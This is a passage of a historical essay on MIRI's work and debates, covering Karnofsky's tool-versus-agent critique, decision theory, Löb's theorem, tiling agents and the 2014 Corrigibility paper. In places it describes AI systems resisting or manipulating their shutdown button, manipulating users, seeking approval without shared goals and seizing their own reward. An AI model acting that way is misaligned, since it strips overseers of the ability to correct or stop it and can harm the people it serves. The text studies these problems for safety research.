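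In the emails, Karnofsky proposed a kind of AI that he thought would make the institute's work unnecessary. He called it the "Google Maps AGI", and sketched it as a short program:

1. Work out what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome by how well it matches what the user wants.
4. Show the user the best action and its likely consequences.

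Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way.

Tallinn answered that somebody could easily add a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best action and carried it out. In his example, the program keeps querying the predictor for which data to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The predictor still only answers questions, but the combination could kill everyone. Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious owner, but thought that such an owner would ignore research on Friendliness anyway.

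Tallinn finally said he thought Karnofsky had to believe that the first general AI would be of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind. He gave this combination less than a 10 per cent chance simply because it had so many parts. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough. A year later, Karnofsky himself objected that the institute's scenario was unlikely because it had so many parts.

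### Whether a Friendly AI would be safe

Karnofsky (2012) published his objections on LessWrong on 11 May, in a long post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had shown Muehlhauser a draft. Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints were generally either right, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

Karnofsky first asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence, that it had an argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched the machine on. The programmers might have made a mistake in putting their idea of safety into mathematics, or the idea itself might be disastrous. The AI might also have a faulty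 picture of the world that caused no trouble until it had changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He also said he did not expect a proof to guarantee safety. He thought an AI might work if its makers could prove that it would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, and would certainly fail if they proved nothing. He expected most of the safety to come from choosing the right thing to prove.

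Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure of 90 per cent, which depends heavily on how good the checking is. If a design relies on 45 independent assumptions and the checkers get each one right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 per cent. If they get each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. Nobody knew the number of assumptions or the error rate, so Yudkowsky was right to question Karnofsky's figure.

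However, Karnofsky's more general point does not depend on the figure. He argued that it is reckless to rely on an untested theory when there may be no chance to correct the first mistake. Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI was extremely hard and might even be impossible, but replied that the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative. Karnofsky believed there was one.

### Tools and agents

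That alternative was the Google Maps AGI, which Karnofsky now called a "tool". Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of general AI. He added that a tool could even help them work out how to build a safe agent. He was annoyed that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which supporters often recommended to him, defined an AI from the start as a system that acts to achieve goals.

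Yudkowsky replied that the program was simple only when described in English. No computer could examine every possible action, so the AI would need clever ways of searching, and its answer would depend on how it searched. Even for Rubik's Cube, researchers took decades to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that outperformed people on hard problems would have to invent new methods and write its own programs.

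Explaining the AI's answers to users is another difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If programmers told an AI to choose answers that people would understand and believe, they would give it a reason to influence people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

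He also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell shares automatically. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Both men concluded that tools would need the same safety specialists as agents.

Yudkowsky did not claim that tools and agents were equally dangerous, and when a reader suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, he said he did not believe it. Another commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator, said that the difference disappears in ordinary work. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

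AI companies later did much the same. The first general systems that many people used were language models, which answered a question and then stopped. They were closer to what Karnofsky had expected than to Yudkowsky's self-improving agent. But developers then connected the models to other software and ran them in a loop, so a model could choose an action, receive the result and choose again. By 2026 such agents were in wide use, especially for writing and running computer programs.

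Tallinn had therefore been right that it would be easy to turn a predictor into an agent. Karnofsky had written to him that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and had expected people to wait until they were very confident that doing so was safe. But agents save so much work that companies released them while still finding out how they misbehave.

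Karnofsky had also hoped that a tool would let people see its reasoning. His program has separate steps for predicting and scoring, which a programmer could inspect, but a trained neural network is not divided into such steps.

The institute's reply was not entirely right either. Language models gave useful answers on almost every subject without anybody first solving the mathematical problems of Friendly AI. This supports Karnofsky's belief that researchers could learn from weaker systems before they had to trust a stronger one, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, who was discussing machines much more capable than people.

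### How many steps the danger needs

Karnofsky's last main objection was that the institute's work would matter only if many things happened in a particular way. A machine would have to jump well ahead of existing software and have the sort of goals the institute was preparing for. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would first change the world so much, or help people study the problem so much faster, that any earlier theory would become useless. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

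His reason was that programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it helped people, so making it more intelligent and making it behave well were largely the same task. A successful general AI might be Friendly for the same reason.

Muehlhauser replied with an argument that did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. Because the research might take a long time, he thought people should start early. He wanted to train specialists who could judge which work was still relevant as AI changed, rather than rely on one theory.

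That argument is much better than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but it supports the institute less directly, as Karnofsky noticed. He replied that if the institute was trying to solve one narrow technical problem, donors could look at what it produced and compare it with anyone else working on that problem, but if it was trying to reduce the danger from AI in general, they had less to check and needed stronger evidence that its people were exceptional.

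Karnofsky was mostly right that AI would not arrive in the form the institute had prepared for. He was also partly right about Siri, because companies train language models on people's judgements of which answers are helpful, which makes the models both more useful and better behaved. But a system can learn to win the approval of the people who judge it without sharing their goals, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of the smiling faces. AI companies now employ people to study the distinction that Karnofsky expected to become meaningless.

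### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky thought the institute's goal required exceptional people, and he did not see evidence that it had them. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and enjoyed them. But he compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that their author can play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation. He also worried that people who believed themselves unusually rational would dismiss their critics instead of improving their arguments.

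Muehlhauser conceded that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. He still thought they were more rational than most people.

The supporters the institute usually named did not reassure Karnofsky. In their talks, Peter Thiel seemed to him to want faster innovation in general, and Ray Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He also gave a better example, the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, which devoted several pages to the danger and discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

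Karnofsky also complained that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, even though they called the theory of Friendliness crucial. Muehlhauser said that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some outstanding mathematicians, and that the institute had to attract supporters before it could have either. This explains why they put attracting supporters before research, but it would also have justified putting off the research indefinitely.

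Karnofsky thought that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating, because it would give the staff a reason to improve. He said donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had supporters, staff and experience.

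### Karnofsky's change of mind

Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. On this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8 lives. But if the chance is one in a trillion, it is worth only 0.008 of a life, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart. Karnofsky called the argument a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for an absurdly large and unlikely reward.

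The institute rejected the argument too, and maintained that the probability of a catastrophe was not tiny. Karnofsky (2016), describing how his views had changed, recalled that most of the supporters he met had nevertheless relied on the argument. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

By 2016 Karnofsky took the danger from AI much more seriously. In his 2012 post he had already called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause for donors. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider category that includes disasters humanity would survive.

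The institute later received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky helped to lead. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The 2017 grant was more than twice the institute's income for 2012.

The grants are good evidence that Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the problem, but weaker evidence that he had been wrong about the institute in 2012, because by 2016 it had different managers and did different work.

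### What Muehlhauser changed

Muehlhauser joined the institute's staff as a research fellow in September 2011, the same month that Louie Helm became director of development. Muehlhauser became executive director in November. He had no management experience, and one supporter described him as "an untrained intern" when the institute put him in charge.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had dealt with it before, and following their advice. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also recommended *The Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

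Yudkowsky wrote that he had always known he could not run the organisation, and had hoped that other people could. He credited the donors with keeping it going until it found Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser doubted that the reforms had depended on extra money, because many of them cost very little and others cost less than renting flats for the fellows had. That seems right, since reading a book or telephoning an adviser requires little money. But a commenter who had watched several other charities go through the same change said that it commonly takes years.

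Karnofsky's post helps date the reforms because he mentions some of them. He already had a good impression of the new managers, and called their strategic plan and monthly progress reports an improvement. But the only targets he could find in them were basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

| | Under way before the post of May 2012 | After it |
|---|---|---|
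| Money | Shared checks on the bank accounts | Search for a bookkeeper, to prepare for an outside audit |
| Reporting | Strategic plan, monthly reports | Detailed public replies to Karnofsky |
| Research | Survey papers for academics | First research workshop, November 2012 |
| Public work | Separation of the rationality training | Sale of the Summit, December 2012; new name, January 2013 |

The survey papers were meant for readers who would not search through years of blog posts. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used moral philosophy, psychology and research on how the brain makes choices to argue that human values are complicated and hard to specify. They recommended theories that define what is good for people by what those people would want under ideal conditions, an idea close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The Computer History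 Museum's short biography *Luke Muehlhauser* mentions two more surveys under way, one of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI and one of recent progress in the field.

These papers made the institute's case easier to find and criticise, but they did not necessarily answer its critics. Supporters had sent Karnofsky another 2012 paper, by Muehlhauser and Salamon, as the clearest statement of the basics. He found that it spent only a couple of sentences on AIs that just answer questions, and assumed that a general AI would be an agent.

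The critique's influence on the later changes is harder to judge. In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser still defended the Summit as a way to find valuable supporters, including a donor who had joined the board. A few months later the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The sale fits Karnofsky's complaint that too little effort went into research. But Muehlhauser had said the institute was only then attracting enough money and interest to think about a research team, so he may have intended to move towards research anyway.

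On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the timeline, the new name better described an organisation that studied AI rather than future technology in general. It also dropped the word "Singularity", which many people associated with Kurzweil's optimistic predictions.

By October 2013, the staff had divided the work more clearly. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser, Helm and Malo Bourgon ran the administration and organised the workshops. His next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook.

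## The mathematical research programme, 2010 to 2014

For most of its first decade, the Singularity Institute's technical work consisted of plain-English designs for an AI. From 2010, Yudkowsky and a small group of mathematicians worked instead on idealised agents, imaginary machines that follow an exactly stated rule and often have unlimited time to calculate. MIRI later called this subject agent foundations.

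### Why the researchers wanted proofs

An AI that rewrites itself has to keep its goal through every rewrite, so small risks add up. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of damaging the goal. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal is still intact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and after 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Testing each new version on sample problems would not help much, because a test that catches most errors still lets a few through each time.

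Yudkowsky made this argument in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a LessWrong post about one of MIRI's "open problems in Friendly AI". He thought something like mathematical proof might avoid the accumulation. If the axioms are true of the machine, a valid proof about the thousandth rewrite is as reliable as one about the first. He did not claim that this would guarantee that an AI was safe. A false axiom, such as one that misdescribes the hardware, could make all the proofs fail together.

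No accepted theory described an agent that could reason about itself in this way. The usual theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, so they are of little use to an agent that can replace itself or that others can copy and predict.

### Newcomb's problem

The institute started with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, built his argument around a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being called the Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is closed. You may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. It has already gone, so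 your choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

Suppose the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. The average winnings are then

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On these figures, taking only box B is better whenever the Predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, so it favours taking only box B.

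Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action can bring about. Let p be the probability that box B is full. The agent's choice cannot affect p, because the Predictor has already left. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal theorists admit that people who reason like this usually leave with much less money, but reply that the Predictor has decided to reward irrational people.

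The evidential theory is not a good alternative, because it fails in other cases. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, most people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, but only because a certain gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet an evidential agent would avoid it, because chewing would be evidence of having the gene.

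### The choice as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent would both take one box and chew the gum. He asked readers to imagine two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who has inspected every transistor but has not worked out the answer does not know what either screen will show, but does know that the screens will agree, even though no signal passes between them. If they see 669,186 in Mongolia, they can infer the same result on Neptune, because both machines carry out the same computation.

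He then imagined that the Predictor scans a man called Andy at 7 a.m., runs a perfect simulation of him, and fills box B according to what the simulated Andy does. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A causal agent in Andy's place thinks, "Even if I took one box, box B would still be empty." But that would require the same computation to give one answer in the simulation and another in Andy's head. Under timeless decision theory, Andy asks which output of the computation would lead to the best result, given that it will be the same in both places. If the output is "one box", the simulated Andy also takes one box, and the real Andy gets the million.

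The gum problem has a different answer because the gene does not carry out Andy's computation. The same people have the gene whatever the computation's output, and they are better off chewing gum.

The argument for taking one box therefore depends on how the Predictor achieves its 99 per cent accuracy. If it models Andy's reasoning closely, the argument still applies, and Yudkowsky thought that a good model need not copy every neuron. But if it just looks up Andy's nationality, because people from some countries nearly always take one box, then his reasoning does not influence the prediction, as in the gum case, and he should take both boxes.

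The puzzle is relevant to a machine that can change itself. A causal agent that knows it will meet the Predictor tomorrow can see that committing today to take one box would cause the Predictor to fill box B, so it would rewrite itself to take one box. An agent that had not rewritten itself before the prediction would take both. Yudkowsky argued that, on a large class of problems, causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent. If so, an AI built on either standard theory would not keep the decision method its makers gave it, and they could not rely on what they had proved about that method.

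This is a better argument for the theory than the money alone. A causal theorist can still say that it is sometimes rational to make yourself irrational, as when someone who can't resist biscuits locks the cupboard.

The theory also had a large gap. To compare his options, Andy has to imagine his computation giving an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 678 times 987 is 669,168 rather than 669,186. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption, so if Andy is certain to take one box, "if Andy takes both boxes, he becomes king of France" counts as true. Yudkowsky called this the "singularity at the heart of decision theory" and answered that the agent does not yet know which of the imagined worlds are impossible. He described his decision rule in words and postponed the formal version.

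Others at MIRI were still trying to formalize reasoning about logically impossible suppositions several years later. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discussed one approach that used diagrams like Yudkowsky's and another in which the agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions. They presented both as attempts, and as a reason to study such suppositions further.

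### Löb's theorem

The next problem was whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's papers cited the theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. He wrote in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm "considers its own output as part of the universe".

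Let S be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write S ⊢ φ for "S proves the sentence φ". Such a system can also express statements about its own proofs, so let □φ be the sentence "there is a proof of φ in S". Löb's theorem is then

if S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

In words, the system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This is surprising because every statement of that form is true if the system is sound.

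The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves □φ → φ.
2. Make a new system, S′, by adding the axiom "φ is false" to S. S′ then proves that S has no proof of φ.
3. If S has no proof of φ, adding "φ is false" to it cannot produce a contradiction. So S′ proves that S′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, S′ must be inconsistent.
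5. Adding "φ is false" to S therefore does produce a contradiction, which means that S proves φ.

### The obstacle for a self-rewriting agent

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a proof system S, that the action serves its goal. Before building a faster successor that has the same goal, uses S and follows the same rule, the agent has to prove that everything the successor does will serve that goal.

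The first agent cannot foresee which actions the successor will choose, since a successor whose every move it could work out in advance would hardly be worth building. It knows only that the successor will have found a proof. So for each possible action b, it needs to get from "there is a proof that b is good" to "b is good":

S ⊢ (□good(b) → good(b)).

By Löb's theorem, S would then also prove good(b). This applies to every action, including "melt down the planet", so the agent can approve the successor in this general way only if S proves that all actions are good. Such a system would be useless as a guide. If S is sound, the agent has to reject the successor, even though the successor uses exactly the same reasoning as the agent.

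One remedy is to give the first agent a stronger system, S₁, which is S plus an axiom scheme stating that whatever S proves is true. An agent that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S, but that successor faces the original problem when it tries to approve a successor of its own. An agent that starts with 100 such layers can approve a line of 100 successors. Each can prove less than the one before, although the machine was supposed to become more intelligent with every rewrite.

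Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it will approve successors much like itself, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They had refined the work with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at the workshop of November 2012, and again at another in April 2013. In the abstract, they claimed to have found technical ways round the obstacle, but said that these only partly addressed "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence". They called their treatment of agents that use probabilities very crude.

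That limitation is serious, because an agent in the real world can hardly ever prove that an action is good. It might instead think that its successor is right 99.99 per cent of the time and accept the risk. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block an agent that reasons this way. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), he did not show that such an agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that weigh outcomes by their probability.

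So the obstacle shows that the most obvious way to guarantee a self-improving AI's trust in itself fails, not that such an AI would be unable to trust itself. Someone who never expected an AI to demand proof of its own safety will find this less worrying than Yudkowsky did, but would still have to explain how to keep the risk from accumulating as the AI rewrites itself thousands of times.

### A probabilistic definition of truth

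The workshop of November 2012 also produced a result about truth. An agent could express trust in a successor as "everything it believes is true", but this requires a definition of truth that covers the agent's own language. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent system of the usual kind cannot contain such a definition, because it could then express the sentence "this sentence is false", which would be true exactly when it was false.

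Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász considered a system that gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P itself. They wanted it to know its own probabilities in the following sense:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Whenever the system's probability for φ lies between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, but it never has to determine the exact value.

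This slight vagueness is what avoids the paradox. Take a sentence G that amounts to "the probability of G is less than 0.5", and try out some values:

- If P(G) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(G) is below 0.45. It would then be certain that G is true, so P(G) would have to be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.6, the system would be certain that P(G) is above 0.55. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
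- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the system is certain only that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around 0.5. It cannot tell whether the figure is slightly below 0.5, so it can give G a probability of 0.5 without contradicting itself.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and described the definition as apparently the first expressive enough for reasoning about oneself. Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke about it in a logic series at Harvard on 15 October 2013, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records.

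The group proved that a suitable P exists, but no computer could calculate it. P gives probability 1 to every provable statement, and no program can decide in general whether a statement is provable. A real agent could use the result only if somebody found a computable approximation with similar properties.

### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from trusting its successor, also makes a kind of trust possible between strangers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who follow that reasoning get 1 point each instead of 2.

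In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code. Economists had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it is fragile. Andrew Critch later noted in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs will defect if a comment is added to one program's code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

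The program that Barasz and colleagues called FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as though both could wait for the other and defect. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof that they cooperate has five steps:

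1. From the programs' definitions, □A → B and □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining the last two lines, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, A and B.

Because the sentence "A and B" is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had found the basic result earlier, in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues credit.

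The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its twin, even though its rule seems kinder than FairBot's. The argument is the same, with "we both defect" in place of "A and B". FairBots cooperate with each other because they look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

The two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, to some extent, use different axioms. FairBot's main fault is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, getting 2 points when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with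 FairBot, but not with the program that cooperates with everyone. The researchers looked for a sense in which some program of this type was the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that others have since checked this form of cooperation by computer.

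These theorems probably spread further than the institute's other early theorems. Researchers not working on the tiling problem could use them, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) re-derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix. Applying them to existing AI systems is much harder, because they assume that each program can prove things about the other. Two companies could exchange copies of their neural networks, but at present neither could prove how the other's network would behave in a negotiation.

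### An off switch that the machine leaves alone

A machine that reliably keeps its goal is dangerous if the goal is wrong. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI would treat its programmers' objections as evidence about what it should want. In 2014 he returned to the problem with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong. Their paper *Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist.

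"Corrigibility" reduced the problem of building an AI that accepts correction to a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then shut down safely. It should not prevent people from pressing the button or trick them into pressing it, and any machines it builds should obey the button too.

To see why this is difficult, suppose the agent expects 100 points from carrying on and gets 10 for shutting down when told to. It would lose 90 points if somebody pressed the button, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 150, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Armstrong had developed a proposal called utility indifference, in which the designers adjust the reward so that it always equals what the agent expects from carrying on.

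An indifferent agent gains nothing by interfering with the button or by keeping it in working order. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by one point, the agent leaves it broken. It also has no reason to give its successors a button. The paper examined several such schemes but left the problem unsolved.

This negative result is useful because it does not depend on proof systems or an intelligence explosion. It shows why adding a reward for obedience may not be enough when a machine has a goal and an off switch. The result applies most directly to machines that calculate the value of each outcome. A system that had acquired a habit of stopping when told might not behave like this, but its makers would need some way to tell whether the habit would last as the system became more capable.

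### The agenda of 2014

At the end of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein brought these problems together in a technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Its three parts were designing agents whose behaviour people could rely on, making agents accept correction when their designers had made a mistake, and giving them human values.

Most of the mathematics described above came under reliable behaviour. So did "logical uncertainty", the question of how confident an agent should be in a mathematical claim it has not yet had time to check. The observer with the two calculators was in this position. The tiling problem became part of "Vingean reflection", named after Vernor Vinge, which covers reasoning about an agent too intelligent to predict in detail.

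The agenda covered human values in much less depth, though they had been the subject of coherent extrapolated volition ten years before. The researchers understandably concentrated on problems they could state exactly. Success on most of the agenda would therefore produce a machine that reliably pursued its goal, without settling what that goal should be.

### Clear concepts or the wrong machine

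Some readers were relieved to see technical papers. One commented under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that a year earlier the institute had seemed to be spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction.

Another commenter doubted that the work was relevant to any AI that people would build. He pointed out that the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own scoring also improve themselves, but nobody would expect a theorem about either to make AI safe. He saw no reason to think that an agent searching for proofs was a better model. If there were ten billion equally plausible designs, he argued, research on one would almost certainly be wasted, and it would be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI looked like. He thought MIRI could do more good in the meantime by teaching rationality and getting capable people into influential positions.

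Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to the theory of chess. Someone who could not describe how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would be too confused about the game to build a good program, although that knowledge alone is not enough to build Deep Blue. Similarly, someone who could not say how an agent with unlimited resources should approve its successor could hardly design a real agent that did so safely. He also thought that a precise but inadequate model helps people state what is missing. For example, critics had used AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, to point out exactly how such an agent might seize control of its own reward.

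The chess comparison works because Deep Blue approximated the ideal player by searching as many moves ahead as it could and estimating the rest. The large neural networks that came to dominate AI do not approximate an agent that proves its actions are good. Nobody can write down such a network's goal as a sentence in logic, so tiling theorems, which concern whether such a goal is preserved, do not apply. The critic has been right so far about the design of the machine, and waiting would have saved some effort.

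Yudkowsky's defence holds up better for the concepts than for the mathematical results. A company that uses one AI system to help train the next still has to decide when to trust the successor, and still needs a system that lets people correct it. The mathematics made those questions clear before anyone had a system to test them on. But it is hard to name a method for making current systems safer that depends on Löb's theorem.

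MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem faded after Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI made good progress on logical uncertainty by finding a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A commenter on LessWrong's page *Löb's Theorem* remembers the theorem as a major focus from perhaps 2011 to 2016.

### MIRI's verdicts on itself

MIRI (2024) says it began concentrating on agent foundations in 2013. In 2017 it turned to new research that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the details private. Its December 2020 strategy update reported that this newer work had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. That judgement was about the work begun in 2017, though people sometimes take it as a verdict on the earlier mathematics. Because the newer work was private, outsiders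 could not check whether the ideas were bad or MIRI had given up too soon.

In its January 2024 update, MIRI went further and said it did not expect research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It saw "a glimmer of hope" in politics instead, because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI's priority was now public communication and policy, and that it hoped for international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

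Duleba (2024) stated the aim more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writing that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected any rules Congress adopted to be unworkable, but MIRI now wanted rules that would bind every major government.

MIRI continued some of its mathematical research. A member of its communications staff told Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had a new team working on the technical side of governance. Abram Demski, one of the researchers still studying how agents could trust their successors, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving and needed funding, according to the list of posts on LessWrong's page *Tiling Agents*. At the end of the year, MIRI had reserves for about two years.

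In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argued that companies train modern AI systems without understanding their inner workings, and that a superintelligence made this way would pursue goals its makers never intended and kill everyone in the process. They called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would enforce by monitoring the powerful chips that training requires.

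The book's argument relies mainly on the claim that training gives people too little control over what a machine ends up wanting. It does not need the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates, and a reader could accept the claim about training while thinking the mathematics irrelevant. MIRI's failure to solve its chosen problems is only weak evidence for the book's conclusion, because a small group that worked mostly on idealised agents may have failed where researchers who can experiment on real systems would succeed.

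## How the concern reached universities and AI companies

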